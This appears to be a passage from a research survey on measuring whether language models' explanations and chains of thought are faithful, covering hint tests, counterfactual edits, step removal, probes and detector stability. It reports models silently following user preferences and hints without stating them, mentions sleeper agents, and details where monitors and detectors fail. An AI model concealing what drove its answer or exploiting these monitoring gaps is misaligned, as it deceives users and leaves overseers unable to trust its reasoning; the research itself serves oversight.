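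In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue reveals the user's political leaning. The cue appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either summarises that leaning or leaves the model to infer it from raw material, such as browsing history.

Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention of the cue: the trace must state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They combine two rates. *F* is the share of all cued answers that follow the preference, and *V* is the share of those preference-following answers whose trace states the decision. The rate of silent adoption is then

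*U* = *F*(1 − *V*)

In the example with 200 questions, *F* is 60/200 = 0.3. If a mention counts as stating the decision, *V* is 15/60 = 0.25 and *U* is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, the same 22.5% as before.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool result than when it was in the user's message, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap in *V* between messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The gap in *U* was smaller (3 to 21 points). OLMo rarely adopted preferences from tool results silently because it seldom followed them at all.

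Difficulty reading the cues does not seem to explain these gaps. Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models to identify the preference directly, and each was right more than 80% of the time. Instructions did not reliably help. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in silent adoption for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for cues in the user's message.

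The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons. Each scenario appears with both opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match one of them. The researchers limited this by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, but they did not subtract chance matches.

### Omitted hints and vanishing signals

An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model cannot be expected to report a hint that it did not recognise. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests for incompleteness by sampling many traces and checking whether any of them mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, at least one of 16 traces from Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model, mentioned it in close to 90% of cases. For the two other models, the rate stayed below 50%.

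Repeated sampling can produce a high rate even when most traces don't mention the hint. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, 89% of sets of 16 would contain at least one mention (1 − 0.87¹⁶). The result shows that the model can produce a fuller explanation, but a single trace would still usually omit the hint.

Another objection is that hint tests have less to measure as models learn to ignore hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this a vanishing signal and quotes Anthropic's admission that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted the user's suggestion in 78% of cases in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues described earlier.

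### Editing what the explanation cites

Counterfactual edits test the reasons an explanation gives, while a hint test examines what it leaves out. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) applied these edits to models that answer questions about images. One model identified an object as a racket and cited its stringed surface. The researchers used an image editor to replace the strings with a solid surface, then asked again. The model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

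A model may be right to give the same answer after its input changes. Suppose it identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If researchers remove the headlights from the image, the tyres and windscreen still support the answer, so the model should still say "car", but its explanation should not cite the headlights. Ding and colleagues give each test two marks of 0 or 1, one for an answer that fits the edited image and one for an explanation that relies only on what the image still shows. They multiply the two marks, so a model must pass both parts to score 1.

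The benchmark has 300 images of everyday scenes, driving and spatial arrangements. A program checks that each edit changed the intended region and left most of the rest of the image unchanged. Average scores for six models ranged from 0.44 for Gemma3-27B to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When GPT-5.2 replaced the model that extracted the reasons and judged the responses, Gemini's score fell to 0.54.

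A low score can have more than one cause. The model may have associated strings with rackets in general and never used the ones in the picture, in which case its first explanation was false. Or it may have used them the first time and then misread the edited image, which is also a fault but doesn't make the first explanation false.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks the model to write an edited input that should change its answer. The main score is the share of edits that change the answer. A model could score well by rewriting the whole text, so the study also measures how much of the original remains and whether the edit affects the parts that matter to the decision.

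Researchers can also ask a model to predict how missing information would change its answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested this on ten models by withholding part of the input, such as the poster or plot summary of a film whose genres they had to name. The models stated what they would answer if they had the missing part, and then received it. In 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the models had predicted. The median rate of change on the film task was 70.1%, while the median predicted rate was at most 9.6% on every task.

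The form of the question may explain some of this gap. If a model predicts that a poster would change its answer but cannot predict the new answer, its best guess may be to repeat the current one. The prompt also described repetition as normal when the missing part would add nothing. For two models, removing that remark raised the median predicted rate on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still well below the actual rate.

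In the mathematical problems, the text and image carried the same information. This avoided the difficulty of guessing what a poster shows and made it reasonable for the models to predict that their answers would not change. Yet restoring the text changed up to 82% of one model's answers.

### Predicting behaviour with and without the explanation

Prediction tests use a model's explanation to predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed two measures for this. Precision is how often the predictions people draw from an explanation match the model's behaviour. Generality measures how well the explanation extends to other inputs, since a precise explanation can still cover very few of them.

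High accuracy alone does not show that the explanation helped, because the observer might have predicted the same answers without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore compares the observer's accuracy with the explanation, *A*₁, to its accuracy without it, *A*₀:

gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, which means they remove a net 30% of the observer's errors. A negative gain means that explanations mislead the observer more often than they help.

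The study tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no predictions from a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The observer saw one profile and the model's answer, then predicted its answer for a similar profile that differed in at most two features. Both profiles came from real datasets, which avoids implausible combinations. There were 7,000 such pairs and five observers, all of them language models. (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses human observers.)

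Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a gain of 11.0 to 36.5%). Averaged over models, the gain was largest on a diabetes dataset (42.8%) and smallest on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit (6.0%).

Explanations also misled observers. For 10 models with published rates, all five observers predicted wrongly in roughly 6 to 15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

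To test whether these gains reflect self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, or about nine tenths as much. This is evidence of some privileged information, but most of what helped the observers was available to a model that had no access to the other's reasoning.

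### Training explanations to be predictive

If explanations can help an observer, developers can train models to write more helpful ones. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using pairs of questions, one with a cue and one without. The model answers both. A second model reads the reasoning trace from the cued question and predicts the answer to the uncued one. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its trace to state that the cue influenced it. Training then favours the rewritten traces over the originals.

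The training does not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggests it was not. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed without giving the suggestion as a reason. After training, it still agreed, but it wrote in its trace that the act would normally count as unacceptable and that it was adjusting its answer to the user's view.

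Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. The cues reserved for testing changed 16% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers on MMLU, so an observer that always predicted no influence would be right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts use

*G* = √(recall × specificity)

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the observer detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. An observer that never predicts influence has a recall of 0, so its *G* is also 0.

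For GPT-OSS-120B, training raised *G* by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On a test of logical implication, recall rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the gain did not come from attributing every answer to the cue. For Qwen3-235B, *G* also rose from 35% to 70% on cues that were absent from training.

The improvement did not extend to every kind of cue. When the cue counted against an option, for example by labelling it incorrect, Qwen3-235B's *G* rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also trained on more general pairs, such as the same question about a different substance. This raised the observer's accuracy by about 2 points, but on two of the four datasets that was because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the explanation. Training on cues did not improve results on the general pairs, nor did training on the general pairs improve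 results on cues. So far, the method seems to teach models to report particular kinds of influence more than to describe their own behaviour in general.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the existing tests measures faithfulness in the strict sense, because the tests only compare a model's outputs with each other. A model's explanation and its answers can agree even when different internal processes produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank call this agreement self-consistency, and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

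CC-SHAP compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It measures these contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. A part's contribution is the change in the output's probability when that part is added, averaged over the possible orders of adding the parts.

Suppose the contract prompt has two parts that matter, the clause and the user's remark. The probability of answering "30 days" is 0.1 with neither, 0.2 with only the clause, 0.6 with only the remark and 0.8 with both. Adding the clause raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes after the remark, so its average contribution is 0.15. The remark adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the clause, for an average of 0.55. The two contributions sum to 0.7, the full rise from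 0.1 to 0.8.

The same calculation for the words of the explanation might give 0.5 for the clause and 0.1 for the remark. The remark would account for 79% of the contribution to the answer but only 17% of the contribution to the explanation, so CC-SHAP would give a low score. The number of combinations doubles with every extra token, so in practice the program estimates the values from a sample of them.

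CC-SHAP needs no specially written hints or edits, and it can detect a mismatch even when the explanation sounds reasonable. But it works by hiding parts of the input and observing the output, and an explanation could draw on the right words but misstate their role. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that their measure, too, is a test of self-consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's inner workings.

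They compared the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and found that the tests' results differed widely. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) also finds that two faithfulness measures can disagree substantially about the same explanations. A result on one test is therefore weak evidence of the result on another.

The main reply is that users mostly need to know what a model will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That would be a bad policy, but users with an accurate description of it could predict which harmless prompts the model would refuse and which harmful ones it would answer. Javadov and colleagues similarly claim to test agreement with behaviour and make no claim about internal computation.

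The reply is convincing when future inputs resemble the tested ones, but weaker when a model might behave differently in untested situations. Parcalabescu and Frank mention sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Such a model could pass every test that did not include those conditions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges that its measure describes average behaviour and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

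### Refutation and confirmation

A mismatch can refute an explanation, but a pass shows only that the explanation fits the model's answers for the edits tested. Suppose the model says that it always takes the notice period from the clause. A tester removes the user's remark and changes the clause from 60 days to 45. The model answers 45, so the explanation passes. If the tester then restores the remark and the model answers 30, the explanation is false, even if it passed every test without the remark.

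An explanation that passes many tests may still be wrong. If it gives the wrong prediction for 10% of possible edits, ten edits chosen at random will all pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If testers never try a certain kind of edit, more tests of other kinds will not reveal failures on it.

A mismatch is conclusive only if the explanation implied a different result. A car without headlights is still a car, so the answer may rightly stay the same when the headlights are removed. An answer that varies between identical runs may also change for reasons unrelated to the edit. Testers therefore need to check that the edit worked and that the result is repeatable.

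In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test explanations this way before the user sees them. Their system uses a language model to explain the decisions of a separate game-playing program. The system splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the state of the game. For example, to test the claim that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove the iron and check whether the decision changes. It labels each tested claim as refuted, corroborated or inconclusive, and removes or rewrites the refuted ones.

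To test each finished explanation, another language model used it to predict the program's actions in five edited situations. Across 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best earlier method and 18% for a version that reviewed its draft without running any tests.

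## Testing chains of thought by changing the reasoning

Hint tests and counterfactual edits change the prompt and let the model write its own reasoning. A tester can also edit the reasoning directly. If the answer comes from the chain of thought, damaging that chain should affect the answer. If the answer stays the same after every edit, the model may have reached it some other way.

### Four edits to a trace

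Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its reasoning traces averaged four sentences. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of the population own at least four televisions.

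- *Cut the trace short.* The tester keeps only the first few sentences and asks for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences did not change it.
- *Insert a mistake.* Another model rewrites one sentence with an error, and the original model continues from there. In the example, the 24% became 20%. The model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.
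- *Paraphrase.* Another model rewords the trace without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.
- *Substitute filler.* Rows of dots replace the trace. If dots alone improve accuracy, the model benefits from the extra computation and not from what it writes.

Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, and filler did not raise it, so hidden codes and extra computation probably do not explain why traces helped this model. Results for the other two edits depended on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the model's answers with and without the full trace differed more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions.

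Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. Models also relied on their traces less for easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model can often answer without the trace. They present each edit as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning to compare it with the trace.

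*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the filler edit to judge answers one at a time. It replaces the whole trace with one "..." and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. It applies this test to traces that had failed a hint test. The two tests can disagree because a model may need its trace to reach an answer even if the trace omits the hint.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, removed the trace entirely on 100 school maths problems and asked models for only a number. The answer differed from the one reached with reasoning in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta counted any difference as faithful reasoning, even if the trace led the model from a right answer to a wrong one. Claude's figure rose to 89% when Mehta drew five traces per problem instead of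 one. Drawing more traces from the same prompt should not change the average score of a trace, so the jump probably reflects a fault in the measurement.

### The step-removal score

Another edit deletes one step at a time and measures how the probability of the answer changes. For a trace of *T* steps and an answer *a*, the score is

*S* = (1/*T*) Σ |*P*(*a* | trace) − *P*(*a* | trace without step *i*)|

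Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with all three steps in place. The probability is 0.85 without the first step, 0.50 without the second and 0.88 without the third. The changes are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.02, so the score is their average, about 0.16. Users of the score treat a higher value as a sign of greater faithfulness.

The average doesn't show that nearly all of the effect comes from removing the second step. Adding seven sentences whose removal changes nothing would lower the score to 0.047, even though the answer would depend on the second step as much as before.

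### Necessary and sufficient steps

Many providers do not release answer probabilities. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, therefore used a version that needs only the answers, and applied it to 16 models on up to six tasks. *Necessity* is the share of single-sentence deletions that change the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of single sentences that, shown alone, still produce it. If every step matters and none is enough alone, necessity is high and sufficiency is low. These are the results for five of the models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on GSM8K:

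| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty also compared accuracy with and without a trace, and sorted 22 combinations of model and task into three groups. In nine, which they call *decorative*, the trace added little accuracy and few of its steps were necessary. In six, which they call *scaffolding*, the trace raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but few of its steps were necessary. In the other seven, which they call *genuine reasoning*, the trace helped and its steps mattered. They conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that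 reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks best predicts genuine reasoning.

The figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. A review has only two possible labels, so a model guessing from one uninformative sentence would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it 1.6% of the time. A likely explanation is that many replies contained no readable answer and the program counted them as changed. Similarly, Kimi-K2.5 labelled at most 3% of reviews correctly without a trace, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Basu and Chakraborty tried three answer formats to rule out a formatting problem, but Kimi scored 0% in all three, which makes such a problem more likely. This fault would not explain the low necessity of GPT-5.4 and Claude, because unreadable replies raise necessity.

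#### Redundant steps

Low necessity does not show that a model ignored its reasoning, because two steps may contain the same information. In one medical question, a patient developed tinnitus after chemotherapy. Claude Opus wrote one step that identified the drug as cisplatin and another about how cisplatin works. Its answer stayed the same when either step was missing. Basu and Chakraborty call such steps decorative, but both steps name the drug, so each could make up for the loss of the other.

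They reply to this objection that if a model has *k* independent routes to an answer, removing a step can break at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. However, the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, not at least 1,000. Two routes are enough to explain the result, because if each leads to the answer on its own, no single deletion changes the answer and necessity is zero.

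One of their experiments suggests that redundancy matters. They wrote artificial reviews, some with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. The models depended more on individual steps when no single cue settled the question. Necessity rose from 3% on the single-cue reviews to 35% on the conflicting ones for Claude, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B.

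*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) handles redundant steps by removing several at once. It looks for a core, the shortest set of steps that still leads the model to the correct answer and is still text the model might plausibly have written. Removing any single step from the core would break one of these conditions. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either from the full trace may change nothing, but the core would have to keep one of them.

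### When a model re-derives a missing step

A model can also work out a deleted step again, because the question is still in the prompt. Suppose it writes "The clause requires 60 days" and takes its answer from that sentence. If a tester deletes the sentence, the model can reread the clause and answer 60 again. The step's necessity is then zero, even though the original answer came from it.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, show how readily models recover. They took nine open-weight reasoning models and problems that all nine could solve. They edited each trace at five points, using seven kinds of edit that ranged from a paraphrase to random characters or a false mathematical fact. The model then continued the trace eight times. In most settings it still reached the right answer in a majority of attempts, although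 early edits did more damage and smaller models recovered less often.

Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of a trace, and models often expressed doubt ("wait", "let me check") before correcting course. This suggests that they read the damaged text and repaired it rather than ignoring it. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy. Lanham and colleagues had treated such a drop as a possible sign of hidden information in the wording. But here the paraphrases removed the expressions of doubt that help a model notice its mistakes, which offers a simpler explanation.

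Basu and Chakraborty accept that their estimates are biased if models compensate for missing steps. They argue that such compensation is unlikely to be systematic because shuffling the steps gave results consistent with deleting them. But neither edit would affect a model that can solve the problem from the question alone.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to limit re-derivation. Asking for the final answer in a new turn gives the model a chance to start afresh. They instead corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from the corrupted text. They then counted how often the error reached the final answer. For Gemma-2-9B, the results followed the difficulty of the task:

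| Task | Accuracy before the edit | Errors that reached the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had changed numbers in the maths problems and arguments in the others, so the kind of edit also differed between tasks. To separate its effect from that of difficulty, they ran the missing combinations. Misleading arguments affected the answer in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a hard arithmetic task. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of edit. This fits the earlier finding on model size, since in both cases traces constrain the answer most when a model could not easily manage without them.

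When a model recovers, this method still cannot distinguish between ignoring the corrupted step and noticing the error and silently correcting it. Jia and Mu used a judge to classify these cases, and the share it labelled as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. It was much clearer whether the error reached the answer, and two human annotators agreed on this in all 500 cases they read. However, in one part of the BIG-Bench Hard sample, the annotators judged that the model had ignored the edit in 40% of the supposed propagated errors, so the 40.9% figure may be too high.

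### Two Regimes: trace checks against human labels

These experiments show how an answer responds to edits, but not whether the response identifies unfaithful traces. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several checks with expert labels from a benchmark called FaithCoT-Bench. Four models had written the traces, on algebra, logic, common misconceptions and biomedicine. The 1,303 traces with full labels divide as follows:

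| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) led to wrong answers. This share depends on the version of the benchmark, and is about 52% using the counts in the original benchmark paper. Annotators could probably tell which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels.

Angdembay and colleagues then measured how well each check ranked unfaithful traces as more suspect than faithful ones:

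| Check | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, right answers | AUROC, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Steps without support, by an entailment classifier | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The judge rated all 1,303 traces with access to the question and the full response, but not the correct answer. The other two rows use 633 traces from the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, because step-removal scores were available only for those.

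#### Why step removal ranks traces backwards

An AUROC of 0.349 is clearly worse than chance because unfaithful traces usually received higher faithfulness scores than faithful ones. Among traces with right answers, the average step-removal score was 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Among traces with wrong answers, the averages were 0.371 and 0.397, so the score was close to chance.

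Angdembay and colleagues explain this by re-derivation. When a step is removed, a model that can solve the problem works the step out again, so its answer hardly changes and the score is low. If the model instead built an argument around an answer it could not otherwise reach, it may lose the answer when part of the argument is removed, which makes the score high. On their account, the score measures how much the answer depends on the written text, so a rationalization can score higher than an honest solution.

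They found the same reversal in a separate experiment. They took algebra problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint at the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. These traces again had higher step-removal scores than correct solutions written without a hint, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This evidence is only partly independent, because the unhinted solutions came from problems the models had solved without help, where the explanation predicts easy re-derivation. Llama also solved 59% of its supposedly hint-dependent problems, drawn from two maths datasets, on another attempt without the hint.

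Reversing the score would raise its AUROC to 0.651, but a developer would need labelled traces to know to reverse it. Step removal is a poor standard for grading other faithfulness checks because a new check that agreed closely with it would tend to disagree with people.

#### Scores that mix right and wrong answers

Suppose a check does nothing except recognise wrong answers. It has no information about faithfulness within either row of the table of labels, but it can still score well overall. The 340 unfaithful and 963 faithful traces form 327,420 pairs:

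| Unfaithful trace | Faithful trace | Share of pairs | Result for this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Right answer | 48.5% | Always ranked correctly |
| Right answer | Wrong answer | 9.2% | Always ranked backwards |
| Same correctness as the faithful trace | Same correctness as the unfaithful trace | 42.3% | Tie |

Its AUROC is 0.485 + 0.423/2, or about 0.70. This matches the 0.696 that Angdembay and colleagues measured on the smaller set when they used the correctness of the answer as the score. Correctness did better than every automatic measure in their comparison except the judge, but it can't serve as a check in practice because it requires the correct answer. A published AUROC of 0.70 on data like these could therefore come from detecting wrong answers alone, and readers would need separate figures for right and wrong answers to tell.

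The judge detects something more, because its AUROC is above 0.5 for both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC for wrong answers is partly due to differences between models, since it ranged from 0.60 to 0.66 when each model was scored separately. The drop from right to wrong answers also varied by subject. AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.880 in algebra and from 0.724 to 0.604 on common misconceptions. The annotators and the judge both read the trace, so their agreement does not show that either identified what produced the answer.

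### Probes and hidden-state trajectories

Activations may contain evidence that the text lacks. Angdembay and colleagues fed each finished trace back to the model that wrote it and trained probes on the activations at the end. For wrong answers, a probe on Llama separated faithful from unfaithful traces with an AUROC of 0.67, while the automatic text-based measures did no better than chance. The probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the judge's on these traces, and averaging the two raised the AUROC from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70. For Qwen, a probe on wrong answers did not reliably separate the two kinds of trace, but a probe on right answers reached 0.70. Probes trained on right answers did not work on wrong ones, or vice versa. These results all come from 126 to 200 traces per model.

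How well a probe works also depends on its training data. Expert labels are scarce, so researchers often create unfaithful traces by telling a model the answer and asking it to justify it. These traces were the easiest to detect, and probes could identify them in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tested. However, probes trained on them could not reliably find the traces that humans had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on traces in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it did better, at least for some combinations of model and subject.

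#### VERITAS

A probe usually reads activations at one point. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follow how they change across the layers of the network and over the course of the trace. Their detector, VERITAS, works in three stages:

1. An open model processes the question and the trace. The program records the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses, divides the trace into five parts, and averages the activations for each layer and part.
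2. The program finds questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful trace and averages the difference between their activations. A *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a state inside the network affects the words the model later writes, translates this difference into words. The words associated with faithful traces include "text", "provided" and "assess".
3. For a new trace, the program measures how closely the activations align with those words, and how the alignment changes between neighbouring layers and parts. A simple classifier combines these measurements into a verdict.

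Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS on the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench and on BonaFide, a set of traces that all follow a misleading hint. VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy over the five datasets of 0.749 when Qwen3-4B processed the traces and 0.737 when Llama-3.1-8B did. The best alternatives averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively.

These results are weaker evidence about the original model's computation than the method suggests, because Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B processed every trace, although other models had written most of them. A model that processes its own prompt and trace again comes close to repeating its original computation, but a different model's activations depend only on the text and its own weights. If two models wrote the same trace for different reasons, VERITAS would give the same result for both. It may still detect unfaithfulness well when it is visible in the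 text. In BonaFide, for example, the label depends on whether the trace acknowledges the hint, which a careful reader could see.

The FaithCoT-Bench results also combine right and wrong answers, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising wrong ones. The judges that VERITAS beat were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a new FaithCoT-Bench subject, VERITAS kept 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy without retraining, but guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so the loss is larger than those percentages suggest. With Qwen3-4B, the average for the four subjects would fall from about 0.72 to 0.64, which removes more than a third of the advantage over guessing.

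#### Information that a model contains but may not use

Even a probe on the right model shows only that the activations contain some information. In the contract example, they may contain both the clause's 60 days and the user's 30 days. Separate probes could detect each number, but neither would show which one determined the answer. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as in the earlier experiment on unanswerable questions.

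Attempts to do this for chains of thought have had weaker results. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore a corrupted step, correct it or follow it. In 11,556 generations, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no reliable effect on which of these Gemma did. Pushing along eight directions together changed about 25% of the cases where Gemma had followed the error. Angdembay and colleagues tried a similar intervention on 51 traces. At the highest strength, pushing towards unfaithfulness changed 22% of Llama's answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. Pushing the opposite way changed 16%, compared with 20% for a random direction. A failed intervention does not prove that the model ignores the information, since the model might use it in a form that a simple push does not affect.

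A probe's accuracy may also reflect how the data were labelled rather than a property of the model. The first probes in Jia and Mu's study classified the three kinds of behaviour with 99.9% accuracy. But the labels came from a keyword rule that was sensitive to the type of edit, so the probes could score well by recognising the edit. With labels from a judge, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%.

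### The indistinguishability argument

Could better edits make internal evidence unnecessary? Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, give a short proof that any fixed set of edits has a limit. Let *R(M)* be the full record of how a mechanism *M* responds to the edits in the set. A detector based only on behaviour computes its verdict from that record, so the verdict has the form *g*(*R(M)*). If two mechanisms have the same record, then

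*R*(*M*₁) = *R*(*M*₂), so *g*(*R*(*M*₁)) = *g*(*R*(*M*₂))

The detector must give both models the same verdict, even if only one of them uses its reasoning trace. More data from the same edits or a larger detector cannot help.

Suppose model A finds the 60 days in the clause, writes the number in its trace and takes its answer from the trace. If the number in the trace is missing or conflicts with the clause, A uses the clause instead. Model B always takes its answer directly from the clause. Both models answer 60 when a tester deletes the step, paraphrases it, replaces it with dots or changes the number to 45, so these four edits cannot reveal that only A took its original answer from the trace.

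Another edit might distinguish A from B. If the tester removes the clause from the prompt but leaves the trace intact, A can still answer 60 and B cannot. The proof therefore applies only to a particular set of edits, and testers can respond by widening the set. The proof is a formal version of the self-consistency objection to tests that edit the prompt. If two mechanisms responded identically to every possible edit, only evidence from inside the model could tell them apart.

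### Unstable detectors

Mohammad and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness detectors give stable verdicts. They trained six kinds of detector. One uses the model's responses to edits of its reasoning trace, and another, their own SIFT, follows the model's hidden states through the trace. They then altered traces in ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing or translating them, and counted how often the verdict changed. The edit-based detector had an AUROC of 0.85 on data like its training data, but 0.64 on other models, 0.61 on other subjects and 0.57 in another language.

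Some verdicts changed even without any alteration to the trace, when the researchers retrained a detector with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its training data. The paper attributes more than 80% of the instability across all detectors to this cause, but its results table supports that figure for only one of the six:

| Detector | Verdicts that changed | Part due to the random seed | Seed's share |
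|---|---|---|---|
| Attention stability | 28.2% | 23.2 points | 82% |
| Four other existing detectors | 25 to 31% | 7.5 to 9.3 points | 30% |
| SIFT | 10.2% | 2.8 points | 27% |

Changes to the traces caused most of the instability in five of the six detectors. The random seed was also a substantial source of error in all six, but developers can easily reduce this error by training several copies of a detector and averaging their scores. On a measure that combines stability with sensitivity to real changes in faithfulness, an ensemble of copies of a simpler detector scored 0.71, almost the same as SIFT's 0.72. SIFT reached that score while giving no verdict on 51% of traces.

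## What a monitor can infer from a chain of thought

People often read a trace to find out one thing, such as whether the model relied on the user's remark instead of the contract. A trace can help with this even if it doesn't describe the whole computation. If it contains "the user thinks it's 30 days, so I'll go with 30", the reader has good reason to distrust the answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer, called a monitor, can predict such things from a trace. The monitor is usually another language model.

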